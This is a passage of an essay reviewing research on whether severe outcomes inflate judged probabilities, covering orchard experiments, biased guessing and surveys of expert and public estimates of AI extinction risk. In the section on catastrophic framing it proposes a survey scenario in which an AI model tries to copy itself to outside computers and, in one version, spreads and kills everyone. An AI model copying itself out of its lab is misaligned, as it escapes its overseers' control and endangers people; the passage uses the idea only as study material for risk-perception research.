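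If severity raises judged probability and absurdity lowers it, estimates might rise as outcomes get worse and then fall once the outcomes seem too extreme to take seriously. Yudkowsky comes close to suggesting this when he writes that 500 million deaths, and especially the extinction of humanity, seem to "trigger a different mode of thinking", and that people who would never hurt a child may respond that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. He cites no experiment for this, and the response is about how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is, so a person could give it and still put the chance of extinction at 20%.

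For outcomes this bad, the severity effect might level off if it depends on fear, because feelings hardly grow with the number of victims. In a survey about chlorinated drinking water that Yudkowsky cites, multiplying the stated risk of death by about 600 raised what people would pay only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. The effect should also level off if people raise their estimates to guard against harmful errors, because they have no reason to go above the highest chance they consider possible. If they think that nobody can prevent the disaster or prepare for it, they should return to their best guess. Neither fear nor guarding against errors gives people a reason to answer below their best guess, so a lower estimate would suggest another cause, such as wishful thinking or the disaster sounding absurd.

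There is very little direct evidence that the severity effect reverses for catastrophes that sound absurd. The drop that Weber and Hilton found for life-threatening illnesses looks like a reversal, but their question concerned one patient, and cancer does not sound absurd. The most severe outcomes in later experiments were the loss of an island, which raised people's estimates, and the death of everyone in a city, which made no significant difference. None of these experiments included human extinction, so a reversal is still a guess.

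An asteroid would make a good test because its size can change the consequences without changing its path. Participants would see a grid of equally likely paths, some of which hit the Earth, and read that astronomers know the asteroid's size. Depending on the version, it would burn up harmlessly, destroy a city or kill everyone. If the severity effect reverses for the worst outcomes, estimates should be higher for the city than for the harmless asteroid, but lower for extinction than for the city. Another version could describe a harmless but bizarre outcome, such as the asteroid turning the sky green for a week. Lower estimates for this version than for the asteroid that burns up would show that strangeness can reduce judged probability even when the outcome isn't severe.

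### Science fiction as a reason for doubt and for belief

In 2007, Yudkowsky included thinking machines in a list of absurd-sounding events, alongside an egg unscrambling itself and the dead coming back to life. Thinking machines now sound much less absurd, but Alexander still names the risk from AI as something he believes and many people have found self-evidently absurd. Such warnings may be easier to dismiss because they resemble fiction. Yudkowsky compares such dismissals to a reader's complaint that a novel about an asteroid strike is too apocalyptic. The reader may be right about the novel, but only astronomy and the historical record can show how often asteroids hit the Earth. Yudkowsky thinks the journalist Joel Garreau made the same mistake by treating slow growth in machine intelligence as a more mature scenario than sudden growth. How fast a machine could improve is a technical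 question, not a matter of literary taste.

Stories could also make a catastrophe too believable. Yudkowsky warns that vivid, specific scenarios can seem more probable than vague ones, although every added detail makes a scenario less likely. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. Someone who has watched several films about robot uprisings might find those detailed stories more convincing than a general warning that advanced AI could go wrong.

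Yudkowsky suggests that films may also reassure people, because in films somebody usually saves the world. Fiction could therefore raise one part of an estimate and lower another. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems will turn against people and a 50% chance that nobody could then stop them, which makes a 5% chance of disaster. After years of such films, the person might raise the first figure to 20% and lower the second to 20%, which makes a 4% chance of disaster. Researchers who asked only for the overall figure would find almost no influence from fiction, even though both parts had changed a lot.

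## Whether severity changes the belief or only the answer

Clara and David inspect the same dam, and both report a 10% chance of failure because there is a town below it. Clara believes the figure. Her credence has changed, which is a belief distortion. David thinks the chance is 5% but says 10% so that somebody will repair the dam. This is a response bias, because his answer has changed but his credence has not. A survey that recorded only their reports would find the same severity effect in both.

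The effect could be a response bias even if people are unaware of it. David might hesitate between "unlikely" and "possible" and choose "possible" without noticing that the town had influenced him.

### Three stages of an estimate

Harris divides the process into three stages, in which a person gathers evidence, forms an internal estimate, and reports it. If severity affects how Clara gathers evidence, she might spend longer looking for cracks and find more of them, and her estimate could be a fair judgment of what she found. If it affects her internal estimate, the same cracks seem more ominous because of the town. If it affects only her report, she gives a higher number but her internal estimate stays the same.

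Most of the earlier findings Harris reviews belong to the first stage. For example, a 2005 study by Gordon, Franklin and Beck found that when people misremembered who had made a prediction, they tended to attribute welcome predictions to the more reliable source. Misremembering the evidence made their conclusions too hopeful.

Harris rules out the first stage for the orchard experiments because the whole grid stayed in view, although selective attention to the yellow cells remains possible. Harris also considers whether people drew on what they knew about real apples. This knowledge should have had the opposite effect, because sour apples are far more common than poisoned ones.

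In *Too Worried to Judge*, Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018) tested the evidence stage with real illnesses. They asked 143 psychology students in Barcelona to rate the severity of breast cancer and of hypertension (high blood pressure) from 1 to 8. Cancer averaged 7.2 and hypertension 5.9. The students then saw figures that stayed on the screen while they answered. Of 100 women over 50, 4 had breast cancer, and of 100 women over 40, 20 had hypertension. A woman with a positive mammogram had a 20% chance of cancer (3 of 15), and a woman who ate a lot of salt had a 33% chance of hypertension (12 of 36).

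The students rated hypertension as more probable than cancer both before the extra information (3.5 against 2.6 on another eight-point scale) and after it (5.0 against 4.1), which suggests that severity did not overwhelm the evidence. But cancer was five times rarer at the start, so a severity effect of a few percentage points could have increased the cancer ratings without raising them above the hypertension ratings.

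Severity was more clearly related to the advice the students gave. Their ratings of how probable and how severe hypertension was best explained how strongly they recommended a low-salt diet. For the mammogram, severity and worry best explained the recommendations, without probability. Colomé and colleagues conclude that severity affects how people use probabilities in their decisions, which is closer to probability neglect than to a severity effect. However, recommendations for the mammogram averaged 7.3 out of 8, so there was little variation for the probability ratings to explain.

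### What each view predicts

Belief distortion and response bias predict different results when researchers change how participants answer or look at what participants do next. In the table, "the gap" is the difference between probability estimates for a severe outcome and a mild one.

| Test | If the belief has changed | If only the answer has changed | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
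| Pay people for accuracy | The gap remains, unless payment makes them study the evidence again | The gap shrinks | Payment reduced overestimates of a rare loss, but severity did not vary |
| Let them answer in private | The gap remains | The gap shrinks if they wanted to influence somebody | Negotiators gave biased estimates on forms that their opponents never saw |
| Observe their later choices | They act as if the severe outcome is more probable | They act as if both outcomes are equally probable | People overestimated a rare loss but usually took the risk, though severity did not vary |
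| Have them answer an unrelated person who has nothing to decide | The gap remains | The gap shrinks | No direct test |
| Ask again when the decision has gone | The gap remains, at least for a while | The gap disappears | Some negotiators kept their estimates, and a related test with forecasters was inconclusive |

In Harris's control studies, estimates were lower when nobody could act, but this result doesn't fill the last row. The people who read that the farmer was helpless never had a decision to inform, so they may never have formed a high estimate. A proper test would give people a decision, let them form an estimate, and then take the decision away.

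### Private estimates in a negotiation

Harris thinks that severity probably changes the internal estimate. This claim goes beyond the mathematics of asymmetric loss, which by itself describes a response bias, in which a person's answer shifts but their view of the evidence stays the same.

Harris's main evidence that such shifts occur in the belief itself comes from a 1999 bargaining study by William Bottom and Paul Paese. Pairs of participants negotiated the price of a used truck. The buyer had instructions to pay less than $15,500 and the seller to get more than $13,500, and neither knew the other's limit. During the negotiation, each estimated the other's limit on a form. The estimates tended to be optimistic. For example, a buyer might think the seller would accept $12,500.

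Unequal consequences could explain this optimism. A buyer who overestimates the seller's limit may pay too much and never find out, while one who underestimates it can usually raise the offer later. But the opponent never saw the form, so writing down an optimistic figure could not improve the deal. When both sides revealed their limits after the negotiation, some of the optimists still believed their own estimates and concluded that their opponents were lying.

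This is good evidence that people can believe a one-sided estimate, but weaker evidence about the severity effect, because the negotiators were estimating a price rather than a probability, and neither side faced a terrible outcome. The researchers also read the forms, so they were private only from the opponent. Harris does not say how many people refused to believe the disclosed limits, and after an hour of haggling, some distrust would be natural even in someone who had made an unbiased estimate.

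Harris's other arguments are less convincing. The participants who contacted the researchers after the orchard and bomber experiments asked only how accurate they had been, which suggests they had tried to be accurate. But people who had unknowingly rounded up would ask the same question. Harris also argues that nobody would consciously inflate their own risk of disease when interpreting a fictitious doctor's report. That is probably true, but it is evidence only against deliberate exaggeration.

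### Guesses that differ from beliefs

Research on biased guessing shows that people's answers can shift while their beliefs stay roughly the same. In an experiment by Windschitl and colleagues, 15 students predicted which of two symbols would be on a card drawn from a pack of ten. They knew how many cards had each symbol and earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. They predicted a given symbol 69% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50% when it had no value, and 38% when it would lose them a dollar.

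This could happen without a change in belief in at least two ways. People might require less evidence before predicting something they want, so that a 40% chance is enough for them to predict a welcome card but not an unwelcome one. Or they might follow their wishes only when the choice seems arbitrary, which is called biased guessing.

To distinguish these explanations, the researchers replaced the cards with factual questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Most people know something relevant, so the answer should not feel arbitrary. If people required less evidence for a welcome answer, the bias should have been as large as it was with cards. It fell from 26 percentage points to a nonsignificant 6.

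The bias returned on questions so hard that people could only guess, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp. Participants chose a given answer 48% of the time when it would win them a dollar and 31% when it would lose them one. When the researchers later asked for probabilities, 71% of the responses to these questions were exactly 50%. But the later questionnaire did not mention the money, so the result would have been the same if the stakes had distorted people's beliefs only while they were thinking about the money.

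A further experiment compared the two kinds of answer. With two buttons, participants predicted the winning symbol 72% of the time and the losing symbol 38% of the time. With a sliding scale from one symbol to the other, the average positions were 53% and 48%, and the difference was not quite significant. In the last experiment, 44 students gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" for every card. Money did not affect the assessments. The hunches were higher for a card that would win a dollar than for a worthless one, but no different for a card that would lose a dollar.

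Paying people for accuracy cannot completely remove this kind of bias, because when both predictions are equally likely to earn the 25 cents, people can choose the one they wish for without reducing their expected pay. Payment is therefore a useful test only when one answer is clearly better than the others.

The wording of the question also matters. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues led people to prefer one side in a close basketball game or endurance race, then showed them most of it. Some participants predicted who would win, and others said who was more likely to win. Logically, both questions should get the same answer, but people chose the side they preferred more often when predicting. Park and colleagues think people tend to go with a hunch when asked for a prediction but focus on the evidence when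 asked about likelihood. They also cite oil and gas experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed even though they put its chance of success below 30%.

Biased guessing does not explain the severity effect, because it works in the opposite direction, making unwelcome outcomes seem less likely. It is also weak or absent when people give percentages, the kind of answer in which Harris found the severity effect. But it shows that researchers can't infer a credence directly from an answer. If changing "will win" to "is more likely to win" can alter the result, changing "How likely is it?" to "What should the farmer assume?" could too.

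### A rare loss that people overestimated and then risked

People's choices might reveal beliefs that their answers don't. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) asked 24 students in Israel to choose between two buttons 100 times. One button always lost 3 points. The other lost 20 points 15% of the time and nothing otherwise, so both lost 3 points on average. The students didn't know these odds, but they saw the outcome of both buttons in every round. In the last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance that the risky button would lose 20 points in the next round.

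The students estimated the chance of the loss at 27% on average, when it had come up in about 16% of rounds so far. At 27%, the risky button would lose 5.4 points on average, so they should have avoided it, but they chose it 80% of the time. Of the 24 students, 15 overestimated the chance of the loss but chose as if it were rarer than it was.

One possible explanation is that their answers were too high and their choices reflected their real beliefs. But the choices also depended on how people felt about losing points. Someone who believed the risky button had a 27% chance of losing 20 points could still prefer it if that loss felt less than 3.7 times as bad as losing 3. That is conceivable, since 20 points were worth about four US cents. To reduce this problem, Barron and Yechiam ran another version with 40 students, in which some faced only gains and each was paid for one randomly chosen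 round. The average estimate was 22% for an event with a 15% chance, and the students still took the risky option 81% of the time.

Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same averages but explain them differently. They think that most people wrongly looked for a pattern in the losses and tried to predict each one. Suppose a student puts the chance of a loss at 10% in four rounds out of five and at 95% in the fifth. The average estimate is

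0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 95% = 27%.

At 10%, the risky button loses 2 points on average, so the student should choose it. At 95%, it loses 19, so the student should avoid it. The student will therefore take the risk in 80% of rounds. Both averages match those in the original experiment, even though every choice fits the estimate the student gave for that round.

Individual results support this explanation. In two of the experiments, 83% of participants were less likely to choose the risky button when their estimates were higher. Barron and Yechiam had also found that people who gave higher estimates tended to take the risk less often. So the contradiction between the averages is poor evidence that people's stated estimates differed from their beliefs.

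Szollosi and colleagues also tested the effect of paying for accuracy. They paid some people only for their choices, some only for their estimates, and some for both. People paid only for choices overestimated the loss most, and people paid only for estimates overestimated it least. The penalties were small. In the group paid for both, someone who was off by ten percentage points on all 80 estimates would lose 20 Australian cents.

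According to the table, a fall in the estimates suggests a response bias. But the people paid for both their estimates and their choices also chose the risky button more often than those paid only for their choices, which is what we would expect if they had come to believe that the loss was rarer. Payment seems to have made some people stop looking for patterns and attend to the overall frequency. An experiment on severity would have the same problem, because a payment that removed the gap might have changed people's beliefs instead of revealing them.

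Both experiments used a single rare loss, so neither can show whether a worse loss would have raised the estimates. But Barron and Yechiam found a similar gap between beliefs and behaviour after a much more severe event. Immediately after a suicide bombing, people believed the risk had gone down but behaved more cautiously. Someone inferring their beliefs from their behaviour would have wrongly concluded that they thought the risk had gone up.

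### Forecasters who already knew the probability

The weather forecasters in Southeast Asia chose higher likelihood categories for severe impacts even though the researchers had told them the numerical probability. They did not have to estimate it, so severity seems to have affected how they translated the number into a category. This is the best evidence that a severity effect can be a response bias.

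This evidence isn't conclusive. The stated probabilities were ranges, so severity could still have slightly distorted forecasters' beliefs. A forecaster who reads "20–40%" might believe a severe flood has a 35% chance and a minor one a 25% chance, and choose different categories to match those beliefs. Researchers could check this by giving a single figure well inside one category, such as 40% in a category that runs from 30% to 50%. If forecasters still chose a higher category for severe impacts, a change in belief would be a much less plausible explanation.

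The same project tested whether a severe forecast still influences warnings after it has been downgraded. Forecasters issued one warning three days before an event and another one day before it. In some cases the first forecast was for a severe impact but the update downgraded it, so the final information was the same as for an event that had never looked severe. A lasting change in belief or a wish to be consistent with the first warning could make the second warning too high. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* found no significant difference overall (F(1, 208) = 3.24), although the averages for Indonesia and Vietnam suggested some carry-over.

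These results may not apply to the orchard task. The forecasters started with a number and chose a category to describe it, while the orchard participants had to estimate a number from a picture. Severity could affect the forecasters' choice of category but the orchard participants' internal estimate.

### Why the difference matters

If severity changes only the answer, asking a better question can recover the person's credence. David might say 5% if the town promised to consider the damage separately, or if a colleague with no power over repairs asked him over lunch. Rewording the question won't get 5% from Clara, because she no longer believes it. The town would need an estimate from somebody who had examined the cracks without knowing what was below the dam, or enough new evidence to change Clara's mind.

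The difference also affects whether people count severity twice. David can report 10% to the town and still use 5% when he decides whether to buy a house in the valley. Clara will use 10% and then weigh the possible loss of her house as well.

Harris proposes an experiment on this double counting. Some participants would estimate the chance of a poisoned apple for a farmer who is thinking about building a fence. Others would make the same estimate and, on the same page, decide themselves whether to build the fence. If people can confine their caution to the decision, the second group should give lower estimates than the first, about the same as for sour apples. If both groups give equally high estimates, the second group has probably counted the poison in both the estimate and the decision.

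Harris acknowledges other researchers' finding that people who prefer a precaution often say they would take it whatever the probability. Such people would build the fence anyway and have no reason to lower their estimates, so equally high estimates would not prove that anyone's belief had changed.

### An experiment that would decide it

A small lottery could separate the two explanations more cleanly. Everyone would see the same grid with 10% yellow cells and read that the farmer needs to decide about a fence. Half would read that yellow means deadly apples, and half that it means sour ones. Within each half, some people would tell the farmer their estimate before the lottery. The others would learn that he had cut down the orchard, so no decision remained, and would go straight to the lottery without stating a number they might later feel bound to repeat.

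In the lottery, a computer picks one cell from the same grid at random, and the participant wins £10 if it is yellow. The participant can instead draw from a bag with a known percentage of winning tickets. The researchers would offer bags with 1% winning tickets, 2%, and so on, and later carry out one of the choices at random. Someone who thinks that 13% of the cells are yellow should prefer the grid to any bag with less than 13% winning tickets, and prefer any bag with more than 13% to the grid. The prize is the same for both stories and nobody can lose money, so participants have no reason to shift their answers as a precaution.

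Suppose the estimates given to the farmer average 13% for sour apples and 16% for deadly ones. If the poison changed people's beliefs, the lottery group that read about it should also switch to the bag at about 16%. If it changed only their answers, both lottery groups should switch at about 13%. A result in between would suggest that severity affects both.

The experiment would need roughly 800 to 2,000 participants if lottery choices vary about as much as stated estimates do. Comparing the gap in the lottery with the gap in the estimates takes about four times as many people as detecting either gap alone.

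A gap in the lottery could also arise if people who had read about poison paid more attention to the yellow cells when they looked at the grid. The researchers could repeat the experiment but show the grid and remove it before anyone read the story. Severity could then no longer affect where people looked, although it might still affect what they remembered.

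## Whether catastrophic framing raises stated probabilities of AI disaster

Harris could show everyone the same grid of apple trees, which contained the right answer. No such grid exists for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but researchers can test for a severity effect without knowing the true probability. The bigger obstacle is that human extinction has no mild version to compare it with. Researchers would have to ask about an earlier event that could lead to outcomes of different severity.

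Suppose participants read that an AI model tried to copy itself to outside computers in 3 of 100 laboratory tests. Half also read that an escaped copy would soon run out of computing time and stop, while the other half read that it would spread and eventually kill everyone. All participants then estimate the chance that such a model will succeed in copying itself within five years. Higher estimates in the second group would be a severity effect. Both versions would have to describe the same company precautions, since participants might otherwise assume that a deadlier model gets stronger protection.

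A second design would keep the question the same and change what people read beforehand. Some would read a story in which an AI system escapes and humanity dies, and others would read an equally long and detailed story in which the same escape ends harmlessly. The stories have to match in detail because, as with unpacking, a fuller description can change a judged probability on its own.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment of either kind about AI. The existing studies changed other things, such as the answer format, the wording of the question or the arguments people heard. If severity raised the estimate for an escape, it would also affect estimates of extinction. Someone who puts the chance of escape at 10%, and the chance that an escape would kill everyone at 30%, should put extinction by this route at 3%. Adding the 3.3 percentage points from the orchard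 studies to the escape estimate would raise that to about 4%.

### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of disasters from nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results. The full report, which Ezra Karger and colleagues published in 2023, also describes a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

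In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

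Extinction was equally bad in both surveys, so severity can't explain the difference. The institute introduced the odds format and the examples together, so it is also unclear which of them caused it. In the discussion below the announcement, one reader blamed the percentage format, because the percentages people see in daily life are mostly between 1% and 99%. Another suspected the examples and suggested testing the two separately, with some people answering in percentages after seeing very rare events and others answering in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

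People's sense of how AI compares with other dangers hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. But people seem to have lacked a firm idea of the absolute probability. Neither set of answers looks well considered, since few participants had probably worked out what their figures implied about how long humanity would survive. If humanity faced a risk of 1 in 15 million in every period of 77 years, it would last more than a billion years on average, which is longer than animals have existed. At 5% per period, it would last about 1,500 years.

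The size of the severity effect depends on the scale. Suppose a more frightening description raised an estimate from 5% to 8.3%. If severity adds a fixed 3.3 percentage points, it would raise an estimate of 1 in 15 million to about 1 in 30. If it multiplies the estimate by 1.66, the result would be about 1 in 9 million. The orchard studies did not test such small chances, so we can't infer from them which is closer to the truth.

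Katja Grace, who leads large surveys of AI researchers at AI Impacts, argues in the organisation's *FAQ* against the worry that a stated 5% really means something tiny. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, she says, would answer 0% or 1% if rounding to a whole number, not 5%. Many researchers also gave figures well above 10%, and it would be odd if these were genuine while the 5% answers were confused. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who have not. If careful thought led people to tiny numbers, their figures should be lower.

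Grace's first argument counts against the idea that people round a precise belief, but it is weaker if they have no precise belief to round. One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a one-in-a-thousand chance sounds high, although they are equal. A person who thinks only that extinction is "very unlikely but possible" could choose 5% on one form and 1 in 15 million on the other without feeling that their view had changed. The comparison with researchers who have thought more about the danger is also uncertain, since they may have thought about it because they already considered it likely. Still, Grace is right that the jump of nearly six orders of magnitude has been seen only once, among the general public. Researchers who work with numbers every day might be much less affected.

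A smaller change of format affected the answers in another poll. In 2024 Grace and Nathan Young asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Participants either typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button to choose a range. The buttons led to substantially lower answers, perhaps because two of them, "<1%" and "1–5%", made small probabilities seem acceptable.

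### Four wordings for AI researchers

The surveys of AI researchers come closer to a proper experiment, because they randomly assigned people different wordings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Each researcher answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

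They also answered a more general question, for which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table gives the number of people, the mean and the median.

| Outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 people: 15.7%, 5% | 1,321 people: 16.2%, 5% |
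| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162 people: 20.5%, 10% | 661 people: 19.4%, 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | – | 655 people: 14.4%, 5% |
| An "extremely bad" result, as one of five kinds | 559 people: 14%, 5% | 2,704 people: 9%, 5% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. Yet the second row's median was twice the first's in both years. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 5.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

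This looks a little like an effect of catastrophic framing. Lack of control is one quality people associate with dreaded hazards, so the phrase may have made the question more frightening. But it also named a specific cause, which could have made extinction easier to imagine even for a researcher who felt no dread. Both questions were about the same outcome, so severity did not vary.

The last row shows a larger difference in 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" should have been at least as high as the others, because that category covers more than extinction and disempowerment and the question assumed that very capable AI would exist. Instead, it was 7 points lower than the mean in the first row. Perhaps researchers gave disaster a lower probability when they had to divide the total between good and bad outcomes than when the question was only about disaster. The gap was less than two points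 in 2022, which makes this explanation less convincing. Some researchers may also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad".

All these differences are about as large as the severity effect in the orchard studies, or larger. Comparing two questions about AI therefore can't reveal a severity effect unless their wording is otherwise identical. Researchers' answers also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 23 points, so a 90% chance of detecting a gap of 3.3 points would require roughly 1,000 respondents for each version of the question. The 2023 survey was large enough for that, so a future wave could include the experiment at little extra cost.

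Grace's team ran another survey wave in 2024, but its results were still unpublished in March 2026, according to Manifold's prediction-market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024). Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Like the Center for AI Safety's statement, this policy view does not imply any particular probability of disaster.

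### Headlines, concern and likelihood

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, that tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk increased concern about such risks and did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

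These were randomised experiments with a catastrophic message, as the second design requires. But the main finding is about concern, and both concern and perceived risk can rise without any change in judged probability. The headlines could also have informed people. Someone who had never heard of the danger might reasonably think it more likely after learning that experts take it seriously.

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They acknowledge the same ambiguity, that a scenario could seem concerning because it is disastrous, because it is likely, or both. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh by extreme concern. Since such a catastrophe would be far worse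 than the spread of false information, the researchers can't have been judging by severity alone.

In 2023 Philipp Brauner and colleagues had 122 people in Germany rate 38 statements about AI's future, separately for how likely they were to come true and for how good or bad that would be. People saw threats to cybersecurity as highly likely and liked them least. A severity effect would produce this pattern, but cyberattacks were already common, so people had good reason to expect more of them.

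Researchers' ratings of 11 traits that AI systems might have by 2043 show the opposite pattern. The researchers rated "take actions to attain power" as the least likely trait, and Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister on the list. This pattern is not evidence against a severity effect, because the traits also differ in how well the evidence supports them. Similarly, the German ratings are not evidence for a severity effect.

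Polls taken after public warnings have a similar weakness. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a US poll from September 2026, soon after several industry figures had issued warnings. About two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Pollsters could attribute this to the warnings only if they had also asked the same question just before the warnings were issued. Even a clear rise wouldn't show whether people were reacting to the horror of extinction or to insiders' predictions of it.

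### The Harvard event

A study from March 2026 collected answers before and after a Harvard event where Nate Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

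*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey that 89 of roughly 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which may be one reason the estimates were so high even before the event.

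| How much people said they had known about the topic | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have affected newcomers most. Their average rise of 12 points is less precise than it looks, because participants chose among seven ranges and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. Nine of the 15 newcomers moved up. If each had moved between adjacent ranges in the middle of the scale, where midpoints are 20 points apart, that alone would produce the 12-point average. Two people account for the fall among the experts.

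There was no control group, but something about the event probably caused the rise, since 29 people raised their estimates and only 6 lowered them. Some of the 29 may not have changed their beliefs, though. Kestin and Soares mention that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a danger may feel pressure to report a higher risk, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and people the talk didn't move may have been less likely to answer the second.

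The familiarity ratings also have a weakness, because people gave them only after the event. Someone the talk had just persuaded might decide in hindsight that she had known very little beforehand, and that alone would make newcomers appear more persuadable.

### Learning from an argument or reacting to the stakes

If the Harvard audience did change its mind, it could have done so for good reasons. Suppose a listener starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She hears a speaker argue that AI systems will develop goals their makers did not intend, and the speaker answers the objections raised on stage well. If she thinks a defence this sound is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, her odds should double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Another listener finds nothing new in the argument, but he pictures his children dying and also goes from 10% to 18%. The survey would record the same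 change for both listeners, though only his is a severity effect.

Kestin and Soares take the change in confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). This is some evidence that they weren't just being polite to the speaker. It doesn't rule out an effect of catastrophic framing, because a vivid picture of disaster can also make people feel surer.

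The larger rise among newcomers doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. Newcomers had the most to learn, since the experts had presumably heard the main arguments before. But the thought of extinction may also have been new and shocking to some newcomers, while the experts had had years to get used to it. The survey mentioned extinction both before and after the talk, so everyone knew how bad the outcome was when they first answered. The talk could hardly have raised the stakes, though it could have made them more vivid.

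The AI Impacts poll included something closer to a control. Each participant estimated the probability of disaster before and after reading one of eleven arguments. Ten were real arguments about AI risk, and the eleventh said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. All eleven came with an introduction that called them arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity, so the music argument had the frightening introduction without any relevant reasons. If fright alone were raising people's estimates, the music argument should have raised them about as much as the others did.

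The music argument was less effective at raising estimates than all but two of the real arguments, which slightly favours the view that participants learned from the arguments over the view that they were alarmed by them. But only about 500 people took part in the main poll, roughly 45 for each argument, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The ratings also suggest that participants did not read carefully, since they found the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimated probability of disaster from 26% to zero.

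In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer twice. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Every group received an argument, so some of the movement may have come from asking people the same question twice.

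In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument, and the results give a better reason to doubt that talk of extinction automatically raises estimates. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, although they had just read that AI might threaten humanity. Estimates rose overall in the rounds without counterarguments. Each round used different people, and AI Impacts did not assign them at random, but the reversal is large enough to suggest that the arguments and counterarguments influenced people more than the size of the disaster did.

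The argument from expert opinion was the least effective in the main poll. A reader of the post noted that it told people experts give extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)". Participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, so many of them learned that the experts were less worried than they were. If they trusted the experts, they had good reason to lower their estimates, even if the subject frightened them.

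## Whether severity explains the disagreement among experts about AI risk

People who study the dangers of AI give much higher probabilities of disaster than skilled forecasters do. A severity effect among the specialists could produce this gap, but so could a tendency among forecasters to dismiss a danger because it sounds absurd.

The 2022 tournament compared domain experts with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points.

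To find out why, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks on this in 2023. By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. This gap is larger than the tournament's partly because the researchers chose people who disagreed. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and the researchers expected the concerned participants to say more than 10%.

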